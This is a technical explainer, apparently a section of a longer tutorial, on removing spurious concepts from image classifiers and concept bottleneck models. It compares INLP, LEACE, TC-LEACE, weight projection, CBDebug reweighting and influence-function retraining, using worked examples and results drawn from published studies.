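The earlier lighting example shows why INLP may need several rounds and how they can remove other information along with the concept. Suppose half of the photographs contain a dog, which adds 2 to the first number of the embedding, while lighting adds a random amount ℓ to both numbers. The best classifier's direction is again (1, −1). Projecting out this direction replaces both numbers with their average, which is 1 + ℓ with a dog and ℓ without one. A second classifier can use this difference, and projecting out its direction, (1, 1), sets both numbers to zero, which removes the lighting information as well as the dog.

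*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) instead projects once, along the difference between the average embeddings of the two groups. In the example, that direction is (1, 0), so the edit sets the first number to zero and leaves ℓ in the second. In tests on removing gender from word embeddings, this single projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. However, INLP did better on WEAT, a test for biased associations between words.

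### LEACE and its guarantee

*LEACE* proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at detecting a concept if and only if the average embedding is the same with and without the concept. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the concept label and every number in the embedding.

One half of the proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average output for a group of images depends only on the group's average embedding. If two groups have the same average embedding, the classifier's average output is therefore the same for both. For any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, replacing a group's varying outputs with their average can't increase the group's average loss (Jensen's inequality). So a classifier that always gives this shared average output does at least as well as the original.

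Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE chooses the one with the smallest mean squared change to the embeddings:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here x is an embedding and μ is the average embedding. W whitens the data by rescaling and rotating the embeddings until they vary equally in every direction. P projects onto the direction that covaries with the concept in the whitened space, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. For a concept that is either present or absent, LEACE removes at most one dimension.

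The whitening lets LEACE use correlations between the numbers. In the lighting example, it uses the second number to work out how much of the first is due to lighting, and keeps that part:

| Edit | Embedding with a dog | Embedding without a dog |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2 + ℓ, ℓ) | (ℓ, ℓ) |
| One projection along the classifier's direction | (1 + ℓ, 1 + ℓ) | (ℓ, ℓ) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
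| Projection along the difference of averages | (0, ℓ) | (0, ℓ) |
| LEACE | (1 + ℓ, ℓ) | (1 + ℓ, ℓ) |

In an experiment on the language model BERT, the researchers removed information about 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions.

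A crude erasure method can make a model seem more dependent on a concept than it is. Erasing parts of speech at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older, cruder method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features. Erasing random directions had no effect.

LEACE's guarantee suits a PCBM-h because the concept head and the residual predictor are both linear in the embedding. After erasure, each class's average total score is the same for images with and without dogs. But the model predicts the class with the highest score, which is a nonlinear step. If scores vary more in images with dogs, the presence of a dog can still change how often the model predicts "table".

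Nonlinear probes may also recover the concept. For example, if one coordinate of the embedding is 1 or −1 equally often for images with dogs and always 0 for images without them, its average is zero in both groups, but its square is 1 for images with dogs and 0 for the others. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can rule out every nonlinear probe without damaging the embedding, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

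He and colleagues point out another limit. A linear probe must fail on the images used to fit the edit, so testing it there provides no evidence. The averages may differ slightly on new images, so the engineer has to test the probe on images that neither LEACE nor the probe has used.

### Why a probe at chance can mislead

Even on new images, an AUROC of 0.5 can hide a concept that is easy to detect within each class. Keep the assumption that 80% of the photographs with dogs show a table and 20% of those without dogs do, and suppose that one number in the erased embedding has these values:

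| | With a dog | Without a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | −2 | −5 |
| Other objects | 3 | 0 |
| Average over all photographs | −1 | −1 |

Photographs with and without dogs have the same overall average, as LEACE requires, so a linear probe trained on all the photographs learns nothing about which ones contain dogs. But among the photographs of tables, any threshold between −5 and −2 separates those with dogs from those without.

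He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the concept and the class are associated. Suppose an edit also made the averages within each class equal, so that with or without a dog the average is m for tables and n for other objects. The overall average would then be 0.8m + 0.2n with a dog and 0.2m + 0.8n without one. These are equal only if m = n, and then a linear classifier can't distinguish tables from other objects. An edit that equalises the overall averages must therefore leave conditional leakage or remove the linear signal for the class.

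In tests on 85 pairs of attributes from the celebrity photographs in CelebA, LEACE left conditional leakage in the embeddings of all four vision models. The stronger the association between the two attributes, the more the results of the overall and within-class tests differed. Another experiment used LEACE on chest x-rays to erase the presence of a chest tube, which is common in patients with a collapsed lung. Afterward, a probe for the tube did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, which would normally suggest that the erasure had succeeded, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

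Conditional leakage may also explain a result in *LEACE*. The researchers erased gender from embeddings of short biographies, then used the erased embeddings to predict each person's profession. The gap between men and women in correct predictions for the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158. This gap compares people within one profession, so a classifier could produce it without being able to detect gender overall.

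For a shortcut such as the dog, it makes more sense to equalise the averages within each class. He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE, a version of LEACE that does this. On the x-rays, a linear classifier regained most of the diagnostic accuracy it had lost with LEACE, and conditional leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. An ordinary probe may still detect dogs after TC-LEACE, because tables remain recognisable and dogs tend to appear with tables.

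TC-LEACE needs examples of all four combinations of concept and class, so it can't be used on the biased training set from the earlier sections, which has no tables without dogs. Ordinary LEACE would run on that set, but if dogs also appear only beside tables, the labels "dog" and "table" are identical, and erasing one erases the other. This is consistent with Pont and Garth's result on Waterbirds, where bird type and background are strongly associated and LEACE and similar methods sharply lowered worst-group accuracy.

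### Erasing a concept from the class weights

An engineer can sometimes get the effect of erasure without editing any embeddings. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) do this with OpenCBM in *Explain via Any Concept*. They train the image backbone, rather than freezing it, together with an ordinary linear classifier, and pull each image's embedding g towards the average CLIP embedding of its class. CLIP's text embeddings can then serve as concept directions for the trained network.

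To remove a concept with the text direction t, they find the multiple of t that is closest to each class's weight vector v_c, and subtract it. Minimising ‖v_c − γ_c t‖² gives γ_c = ⟨v_c, t⟩ / ‖t‖², so the new weights are

ṽ_c = v_c − (⟨v_c, t⟩ / ‖t‖²) t = Π v_c, where Π = I − t tᵀ / ‖t‖²

Π is the matrix that projects out t. It is symmetric, so it can move from one side of an inner product to the other:

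⟨g, ṽ_c⟩ = ⟨g, Π v_c⟩ = ⟨Π g, v_c⟩

The left side is the total from the original embedding with edited weights, and the right side is the total from the erased embedding with the original weights. They are equal for every image and class. For example, with the embedding (2, 1), the weights (0.6, 0.8) and the direction (1, 0), editing the weights gives (0, 0.8) and a total of 0.8. Erasing the direction from the embedding gives (0, 1) and the same total.

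The equality requires a linear classifier. In a PCBM-h, an engineer could write the concept head and the residual predictor as one set of weights on the embedding and project the "dog" direction out of it. This would remove the response to that direction through both parts, but the individual concept scores would no longer add up to the prediction. An engineer could also build LEACE into the weights by using the transpose of its matrix and adjusting the constants.

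OpenCBM also shows how a remainder can keep predictions unchanged after a concept is deleted. It writes each weight vector v_c as a weighted sum of the user's chosen concepts plus a remainder, R_c. If someone takes "dog" off the list and solves for the sum again, R_c includes whatever the other concepts can't express. The total still equals v_c exactly, so no prediction changes. Because the list only explains fixed weights, changing them requires the projection.

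Tan and colleagues tested the projection on the 200 bird species by removing each species' name in turn. Accuracy on the named species fell in 173.6 of the 200 cases, averaged over three trained models. When they removed "Sooty Albatross", accuracy dropped sharply on that species, rose on some other species and fell on others.

This is fair evidence that the text directions match something in the image features, but weaker evidence of a clean removal. The count includes any drop in accuracy, and each species has only about 30 test photographs, so a single new error is enough for a species to count. Tan and colleagues also don't report how often accuracy falls after removing a random direction or the name of a different bird. A species' name is the most useful concept for recognising it, so the test doesn't show whether the method can remove a minor shortcut and leave the rest intact.

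### Collateral damage in medical images

In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit and the damage of projecting out a shortcut. They added an artefact to some training images of one class in each of three datasets: a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view for melanomas, a timestamp for diseased tissue in endoscopy images, and extra brightness for chest x-rays with an enlarged heart. Then they tested a ResNet-50 on clean images and on images that all had the artefact.

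The plain edit projects out the artefact's direction for every image. The reactive version does so only for images that meet a condition, such as containing the artefact according to its concept direction.

| Dataset and test images | No edit | Plain projection | Reactive projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, clean | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions, with artefact | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
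| Endoscopy, clean | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Endoscopy, with artefact | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Chest x-rays, clean | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Chest x-rays, with artefact | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The plain projection greatly improved accuracy on images with the artefact but lowered it by 5 to 14 points on clean ones. Pahde and colleagues describe all their methods as maintaining high accuracy on clean images, which overstates how well this one did.

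The reactive version fully restored accuracy on clean images because it left them unedited. On images with the artefact, it did no better than the non-reactive version because it made nearly the same edit. It therefore limits how many images are damaged but does little to reduce the damage to those it edits. It also relies on detecting the artefact correctly, which is realistic for a timestamp but harder for a dog, because the dog score also responds to carpets.

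Some of the shortcut survived deletion. For the skin lesions, the share of the model's evidence that came from the artefact's region fell only from 0.55 to 0.44. For the x-rays, a measure of the model's sensitivity to brightness fell only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.30, even though accuracy on the brightened images rose by 32 points.

### Disentangled and anchored directions

If collateral damage comes from overlapping directions, an engineer can try to find directions that don't overlap. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* fits all the concept directions together and adds a penalty to the usual objective:

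α ‖C Cᵀ − I‖²

When the directions have length 1, the entries of CCᵀ are the cosines of the angles between them, so the penalty is zero when all the directions are orthogonal. The backbone stays frozen. If α is too large, the directions become orthogonal but no longer detect their concepts, so the researchers monitor detection during the fit. On CelebA, average detection stayed about the same, but it improved for some concepts, such as "pale skin", and worsened for others, such as "young".

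They used an artificial shortcut to test how disentangling the concept directions affects removal. They put a timestamp on 40% of the training photographs of blond people and on 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the photographs with a timestamp and to 10% of those without one, which made the directions for "timestamp" and "box" overlap. Projecting out the ordinary timestamp direction raised accuracy slightly on photographs with a timestamp but clearly lowered it on those without one. Projecting out the disentangled direction gave good accuracy on both.

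In the dog and fur example, changing the fur direction to (0, 1) would give the embedding (2, 0) a fur score of 0, so deleting "dog" would leave no trace of it in the fur score. But the furry cat at (1.2, 1.6) would still have a dog score of 1.2. Changing the dog direction to (0.8, −0.6) would bring that score to 0, but this direction isn't at right angles to (0, 1). In two dimensions, no pair of directions at right angles can avoid both errors if the backbone represents dogs and fur along overlapping directions. An embedding with hundreds of numbers allows many more directions, which may be why detection suffered so little.

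*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* prevents the overlap during training instead. The researchers trained small networks to compress and reproduce colours, and used about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 to pull "red" towards the first dimension of the compressed representation. One design used only this pull, while another also pushed all colours away from that dimension so that only red would be encoded there.

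When they permanently set the dimension's weights to zero, both designs lost red. Its reconstruction error rose from 0 to 0.33 and 0.34, about what a random colour would give. In the first design, the error for cyan, the opposite of red, also rose to 0.34. In the second, cyan and the five other colours tested were unharmed. Removing red without harming other colours therefore required a dimension that nothing else used.

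The results come from tiny networks with four or five dimensions, and the researchers chose the examples from 60 training runs partly because their edits were so selective. Across all the runs, the selectivity of permanent removal varied considerably. The method also has to shape the network during training, so it can't be used on a frozen backbone.

### Intervening through a probe

Using a concept direction to erase a concept is an intervention through a probe. Koh and colleagues objected that it is unclear how to intervene this way without also changing other concepts.

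In 2024, Sonia Laguna, Ričards Marcinkevičs and colleagues proposed a way to do it in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their method works on a trained network without a concept layer and needs a small validation set with concept labels. They train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activations z. When a user supplies corrected concept values c′, they look for new activations z′ that agree with the correction and stay close to the old ones:

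min over z′ of λ L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

L measures the difference between the probe's output and what the user specified, d is a distance, and λ sets the balance between L and d. The rest of the network then computes its prediction from z′.

For a linear probe with weights w and constant b, and the usual Euclidean distance, the smallest edit that sets the probe's output to a chosen value s* is

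z′ = z − (⟨w, z⟩ + b − s*) w / ‖w‖²

When s* is the same for every image, this is a projection along w plus a constant shift, so it has the same weaknesses as a single projection. In the running example, setting the dog score of (2, 0) to zero gives (0, 0), which also removes the fur score.

If the probe covers both concepts, the user can set the dog score to 0 while keeping the fur score at 1.2. The only embedding with those scores is (0, 1.5). But the original fur score came entirely from the overlap with "dog", so this edit adds evidence of fur that the photograph never contained. Holding the other scores fixed is correct only if they were accurate before the edit.

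Laguna and colleagues show that correcting concepts through the probe can improve predictions, and that fine-tuning the network for this purpose makes the corrections more effective. On chest x-rays, their fine-tuned networks responded better to corrections than concept bottleneck models did. Their method answers the practical part of the objection by giving a procedure for changing the activations. The improved predictions don't show that only the named concept changes, because a prediction can improve even if the edit also alters other things.

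The objection also applies to the models that Koh and colleagues offered as the alternative. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts in a standard concept bottleneck model can increase its error, which they attribute to leakage. A separate score for each concept is easy to edit, but the edit also changes other information if the score encodes more than that concept.

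## Deciding whether to retrain after removing a concept

After deleting "dog", an engineer can keep the rest of the head as it is or refit it on the training photographs without the dog score. The two options can give very different results. Keeping the rest of the head shows what the trained model relied on, because nothing else has changed, while refitting shows what a model would have learned from the same photographs without a dog score.

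Suppose the fur score is half the dog score in every training photograph, and the head gives "table" a weight of 1.0 for dog and none for fur. A weight of 2.0 on fur would have the same effect, but would incur a larger penalty during training. If the engineer deletes "dog", a photograph with a dog score of 1.2 loses 1.2 from its total for "table", which may well change the answer. Refitting the head can recover almost all of that loss by putting a weight of nearly 2.0 on the photograph's fur score of 0.6. Although the original model depended heavily on the dog score, the refitted model does about as well on these photographs without it, and still depends on dogs through the fur score.

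On the training images, the order of the three heads is fixed. Let J be the quantity that training minimises, the average loss plus the penalty. The original head has the lowest J of all heads. The refitted head has the lowest J of those that give "dog" no weight, and the head after deletion is one of those. With the same penalty throughout,

J(original) ≤ J(refitted) ≤ J(after deletion)

The gap on the right measures how much the other concepts can compensate once their weights can change, and the gap on the left measures what only the dog score could contribute. This order is not guaranteed for accuracy on test images, especially for groups that are rare in training, such as tables without dogs.

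### Removal and retraining with six users

Enouen and Galhotra tested concept removal with and without retraining on PCBMs with a large CLIP backbone. They used Waterbirds and a version of MetaShift with only cats and dogs, where the shortcut is whether the photograph shows an indoor or outdoor scene. Six graduate students in computer science looked at the concepts each model used and marked those that seemed spurious. The researchers removed the marked concepts for every class. They then compared making no further changes, refitting the linear head on the same images, and refitting it with their own method, CBDebug, which reweights the training images and alters some of them. They also tested the reweighting and the alterations separately.

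The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the six sessions, or over three training runs for the unedited model.

| Treatment | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, average | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 63.5 ± 1.3 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 92.9 ± 0.4 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Removal only | 61.2 ± 18.8 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 89.0 ± 4.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
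| Removal, ordinary refit | 66.9 ± 2.8 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 93.1 ± 0.7 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
| Reweighting only | 80.0 ± 8.0 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 93.1 ± 0.4 | 87.3 ± 1.8 |
| Augmentation only | 64.5 ± 4.8 | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 92.6 ± 1.7 | 86.3 ± 4.5 |
| CBDebug | 73.6 ± 6.3 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 93.4 ± 1.0 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

Removal alone lowered average worst-group accuracy on both datasets, but not in every session. On Waterbirds, the unedited average was 25.8, and the six students' edits gave a mean of 13.9 with a standard deviation of 15.8. That standard deviation is too large for all six values to lie between 0 and 25.8, so at least one student's edit must have raised accuracy above the unedited average. The students often disagreed about which concepts to remove, with average agreement of 51.4% on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift.

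CBDebug doubled worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a gain large enough to stand out despite the spread. Reweighting alone scored higher, at 55.6%, but the 3.7-point gap is too small to rank the two methods, given six sessions and standard deviations of 15 to 16 points. On MetaShift, CBDebug had both the best result and the smallest spread.

Removal alone worked slightly better with PIP-Net, whose concepts are image patches instead of words. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 71.9% to 74.4% on Waterbirds and from 52.4% to 55.0% on MetaShift. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that removal works better with PIP-Net because it uses 100 to 200 concepts, while the PCBM's sparse head uses about 10 to 30. CBDebug raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy to 79.4% on Waterbirds and 57.3% on MetaShift.

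### The same test with automated feedback

The researchers then replaced the students with a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, using it to choose which concepts to remove based on their names. It removed more concepts than the students had. Using the model let the researchers add two datasets, CelebA (blond or dark hair, with gender as the shortcut) and ISIC (benign or malignant skin lesions, with artefacts such as rulers and ink). The table shows worst-group accuracy, except for ISIC, where it shows AUROC in percent (guessing gives 50).

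| Treatment | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 3.7 |
| Removal only | 2.5 ± 1.1 | 79.6 ± 12.7 | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 41.7 ± 16.9 |
| Removal, ordinary refit | 38.0 ± 5.5 | 83.0 ± 2.2 | 22.2 ± 5.9 | 37.7 ± 5.9 |
| Reweighting only | 61.9 ± 15.8 | 84.1 ± 5.2 | 53.3 ± 5.3 | 52.6 ± 5.2 |
| Augmentation only | 32.9 ± 6.7 | 84.4 ± 4.8 | 38.9 ± 12.6 | 18.6 ± 8.1 |
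| CBDebug | 58.3 ± 6.0 | 87.5 ± 2.8 | 51.3 ± 3.9 | 58.0 ± 11.6 |

CBDebug beat the unedited model on all four datasets, but on CelebA, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7% even as accuracy improved for the worst group. On ISIC, the unedited model ranked lesions worse than chance, and CBDebug ranked them only slightly better than chance.

Removal alone reduced average accuracy on CelebA from 76.2% to 19.9%, far below random guessing between two classes, probably because the head classified nearly everyone as blond, the rarer class. Before the edit, the top concepts for dark hair were "male face", "blackness", "box" and "building", and those for blond hair were "less visible roots", "more visible roots" and "female face". Deleting the concepts unrelated to hair leaves almost no evidence for dark hair, while blond hair keeps two concepts about hair roots.

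### How CBDebug reweights and alters the images

CBDebug first labels each training image with the model's own scores for the marked concepts, such as "beach" and "forest", because it has no labels for the background. Let v be the list of these scores for one image and y the image's class.

The second step, reweighting, uses a method called permutation weighting, by David Arbour and colleagues. The engineer makes a copy of all the pairs (y, v) and shuffles the classes in the copy, which breaks any link between class and background. A classifier then learns to tell shuffled pairs from real ones. If η(y, v) is the probability it gives that a pair is shuffled, the image's weight is

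u = η(y, v) / (1 − η(y, v))

With η = 0.8 the weight is 4, and with η = 0.2 it is 0.25. Because the two sets are the same size, a perfect classifier would give u = p(y)p(v) / p(y, v), which is how many times as common the pair would be if class and background were unrelated. A waterbird in a forest therefore gets a higher weight than a waterbird on a beach. To make the weights more stable, the researchers compute each one with a classifier that wasn't trained on that image and average the weights over five shuffles.

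Enouen and Galhotra report the average weights for one user's feedback on Waterbirds. The last column shows the weights that would make bird and background exactly independent, given the group sizes.

| Group | Training images | CBDebug's average weight | Weight for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
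| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the waterbird images and 39% of their total weight after CBDebug's reweighting. That share would have to be 74% for bird and background to be independent. CBDebug weakens the link between bird and background but doesn't remove it, probably in part because the concept scores measure the background imperfectly.

The third step, augmentation, alters images that fit the shortcut, which have low weights. The engineer subtracts each weight from the largest one, rescales the results to run from 0 to 1 and squares them to get the probability of altering each image. An altered image blends 75% of the original with 25% of a picture of a marked concept. A waterbird on water might get an overlay of bamboo and keep the label "waterbird".

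For the PCBM on Waterbirds, augmentation appears to add nothing, and nearly all the gain comes from reweighting. With the students' feedback, augmentation alone left worst-group accuracy at 25.9%, below the 33.2% of an ordinary refit. With the automated feedback, raising the probabilities to the tenth power instead of squaring them, which alters fewer images, raised worst-group accuracy from 58.3% to 62.5%.

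In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary image classifiers, then refitted only the last layer on held-out images. They varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1 in both stages. Refitting clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out images were better balanced than the original training images. Their last layer uses the full embedding instead of concept scores, but refitting a PCBM's head is otherwise the same operation. Deleting a concept does not change the balance of the images. In the Waterbirds training set the ratio is about 0.05 for both kinds of bird, so a refitted head still gains by predicting the bird from the background.

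Reweighting needs at least a few training images from every group. In Waterbirds-100, a version of the dataset that *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land occur only in the test set. In the earlier example, tables without dogs also occur only in the test set. Reweighting can't increase the influence of images that are missing from the training set, so the engineer would have to collect or construct some.

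### New shortcuts in place of the deleted ones

Enouen and Galhotra list the top concepts for each class before and after retraining, and the lists show that the retrained head uses substitutes for the removed concepts. For landbirds, the top concepts included "forest" and "tree" before the edit and "bamboo" after removal and an ordinary refit. For waterbirds, "water" replaced "harbor" and "lake". In the MetaShift model, "bookcase" had been evidence for a cat because it suggests an indoor scene, and the refitted head used "bedroom" instead. On CelebA, "male face" disappeared from the evidence for dark hair, and "counter", "ceiling" and "pillar" appeared.

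The substitutes were available because the bank contains hundreds of concepts that the sparse head had not used. The students saw only the concepts in use, so they could not mark "water" or "bamboo" as spurious. While "harbor" and "lake" were present, "water" improved the fit too little to offset its penalty, but it improved the fit enough once they were removed. An engineer who plans to refit should therefore screen the whole bank for related concepts, or repeat the removal and refit until no new ones appear.

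After CBDebug, the top concepts for waterbirds were "duck-like body", "hooked seabird beak", "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape". Enouen and Galhotra describe the new concepts as more robust, but the concepts' names are weak evidence for this. Three of the five are orange features, which is an odd basis for recognising a waterbird, and these scores may respond to something else in the picture. CBDebug's list for cats includes "bird", and its list for dark hair includes "granite", "mirror" and "house". The rise in worst-group accuracy is better evidence that the head uses the background less.

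### Why removal hurt here after helping elsewhere

Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported gains rather than losses from pruning without retraining, but their experiment differed in ways that favoured that result. They pruned one concept for one class and gained most when they also rescaled. Enouen and Galhotra removed several concepts for both classes and didn't rescale. With only 10 to 30 concepts in use, removing several can take away most of the evidence for one class and little for the other.

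The measures also differ in that accuracy on the shifted class alone rises whenever the model favours that class, while worst-group accuracy falls when the model favours either class, because the other class then contains the worst group.

Removing a concept can raise worst-group accuracy even without retraining. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak and colleagues compared deleting the spurious concepts from a trained model with training a new model that never had them.

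| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 46.5 ± 2.9 | 23.9 ± 2.7 |
| Concepts removed after training | 68.3 ± 10.1 | 37.8 ± 12.0 |
| Trained without the concepts | 60.3 ± 3.5 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |

They treat the last two rows as comparable because the intervals overlap. Their model combines the concepts into a few intermediate scores, and the weights behind each score are non-negative and sum to one. Rescaling after a deletion restores that sum, so no intermediate score shrinks just because it has lost a concept. They also removed every spurious concept listed in the dataset's definition. That left no listed background concept like "water" to replace "harbor", which may be why training without the concepts also worked well. Nobody has tested whether the rescaling, the complete list or the different kind of head matters most.

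After deleting a concept, an engineer can quickly check whether an ordinary PCBM has shifted towards predicting one class by refitting only the constants b_k and leaving every weight unchanged. This restores the balance between the classes without letting the weight on "fur" change to compensate for the loss of "dog". If worst-group accuracy recovers, the loss in accuracy came mainly from the shift towards one class. If it stays low, the remaining weights don't separate the classes well enough, and the head needs a full refit.

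### Approximating a retrained model

Retraining a PCBM's head is quick, but retraining an original concept bottleneck model includes retraining its concept predictor, which can take hours. In *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) estimate the result of retraining by using influence functions, a statistical technique for predicting how a fitted model would change if its training data changed.

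Let θ be the model's trained parameters. Training has brought the slope of the loss to about zero at θ. Removing a concept changes the loss to L_new, whose slope at θ is no longer zero. Dividing this slope by the curvature of the new loss gives an estimate of how far away its minimum lies:

θ_new ≈ θ − H⁻¹ ∇L_new(θ)

Here ∇L_new is the slope and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. For a single parameter with trained value 5 and new loss (θ − 3)², the slope is 4 and the curvature is 2. The step is 4/2 = 2, which moves the parameter from 5 to 3, exactly the new minimum. A neural network's loss isn't a parabola, so the step only gets close to the minimum.

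Removing a concept also removes an output from the concept predictor, and the formula can't handle a change in the number of parameters. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the concept's row of weights in the last layer as a row of zeros, take the step, and then delete the row. They take a second step for the label predictor, using the concept scores from the edited concept predictor. The Hessian of a large network is too big to invert directly, so they use a faster approximation called EK-FAC.

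The 2026 successor, *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin et al.), keeps these formulas for removing a concept and adds a dataset of skin lesions. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect model, followed by the running time in minutes.

| Dataset | Full retraining | Editable CBM | Controllable CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee x-rays | 0.845 (258.8) | 0.840 (2.4) | 0.841 (2.3) |
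| Birds (CUB) | 0.781 (87.2) | 0.779 (0.6) | 0.779 (0.5) |
| Skin lesions (Derm7pt) | 0.770 (36.1) | not tested | 0.761 (0.3) |

The approximation was more than 100 times faster than full retraining and lost less than one point of F1. The advantage shrank for larger edits. When Lin and colleagues removed 2 to 20 bird concepts, they reported a speed-up of more than threefold, and the performance gap to full retraining widened slightly. Errors did not build up when they cleaned a noisy dataset in ten successive edits.

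These experiments removed concepts at random, 1 of 10 for the x-rays and 10 of 112 for the birds. They show that the shortcut calculation comes close to the accuracy of a retrained model, but they don't show that it stops a model from relying on a spurious concept. The calculation approximates an ordinary retrained model, so a good approximation would also tend to replace "harbor" with "water".

Both teams also use influence functions to rank concepts by importance. On the bird dataset, removing the ten most influential concepts lowered F1 by more than 0.025, and removing the ten least influential changed it by less than 0.005. This calculation lets the other weights adjust, so a small change means that the model could perform about as well without the concept, though the trained model may still have relied on it.

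The method is less useful for a PCBM, where only the head needs refitting, so avoiding the refit saves little computation. The formula also assumes a smooth loss, but the PCBM's penalty has a kink at zero, where most of the weights lie. A step that doesn't account for the kink can't predict which unused concepts would get nonzero weights.

### Removing a whole family of concepts before training

*DCBM* (Prasse, Knab et al., 2025) removes concepts before training the head. A segmentation or detection model cuts regions out of the training photographs, and the engineer groups similar regions and uses each group's average embedding as a concept direction. The concept scores follow the PCBM formula. To remove "stone", the engineer computes CLIP's text embedding of the word and discards every direction whose cosine similarity with that embedding exceeds a threshold. This guards against substitutes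 better than deleting a single name, because it also removes other directions similar to "stone".

On the bird dataset, accuracy was 81.8% both with the stone concepts and after retraining without them. Removing the concepts related to "gull" raised accuracy by 0.4 points, even though several of the species are gulls. In both cases, the removed concepts no longer appeared in the explanations for a gull.

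A model trained without stone concepts therefore classifies birds just as well on average. The first model may still have relied on stones, because Prasse and colleagues didn't test it with the stone scores deleted and its other weights unchanged. The second model may also still use information about stones. By default the bank has 2,048 concepts, far more than the 768 numbers in the embedding, so the remaining scores can probably reproduce whatever the stone scores contained. An average over 200 species could also hide a change in accuracy for the few that often perch on rocks.

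### A rule for choosing

To find out what a trained model relies on, an engineer should delete the concept without refitting anything and report the value that replaced it. This test has to come before any retraining, because retraining overwrites the weights being tested. To find out whether the task needs the concept at all, the engineer should remove it and closely related concepts from the whole concept bank, then refit the head on the same images with the same penalty.

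An ordinary refit on biased images is a poor default for a model that people will use. If the training set has images of every combination of concept and class, the engineer should reweight them and refit. If a combination is missing, the engineer needs to find images of it first. Removal without retraining is also worth trying because it takes almost no effort, and the engineer should choose between the two by worst-group accuracy on held-out images. If nobody can obtain a photograph of a table without a dog, the engineer can't tell whether either edit has worked, and good average accuracy is not a reason to deploy one.
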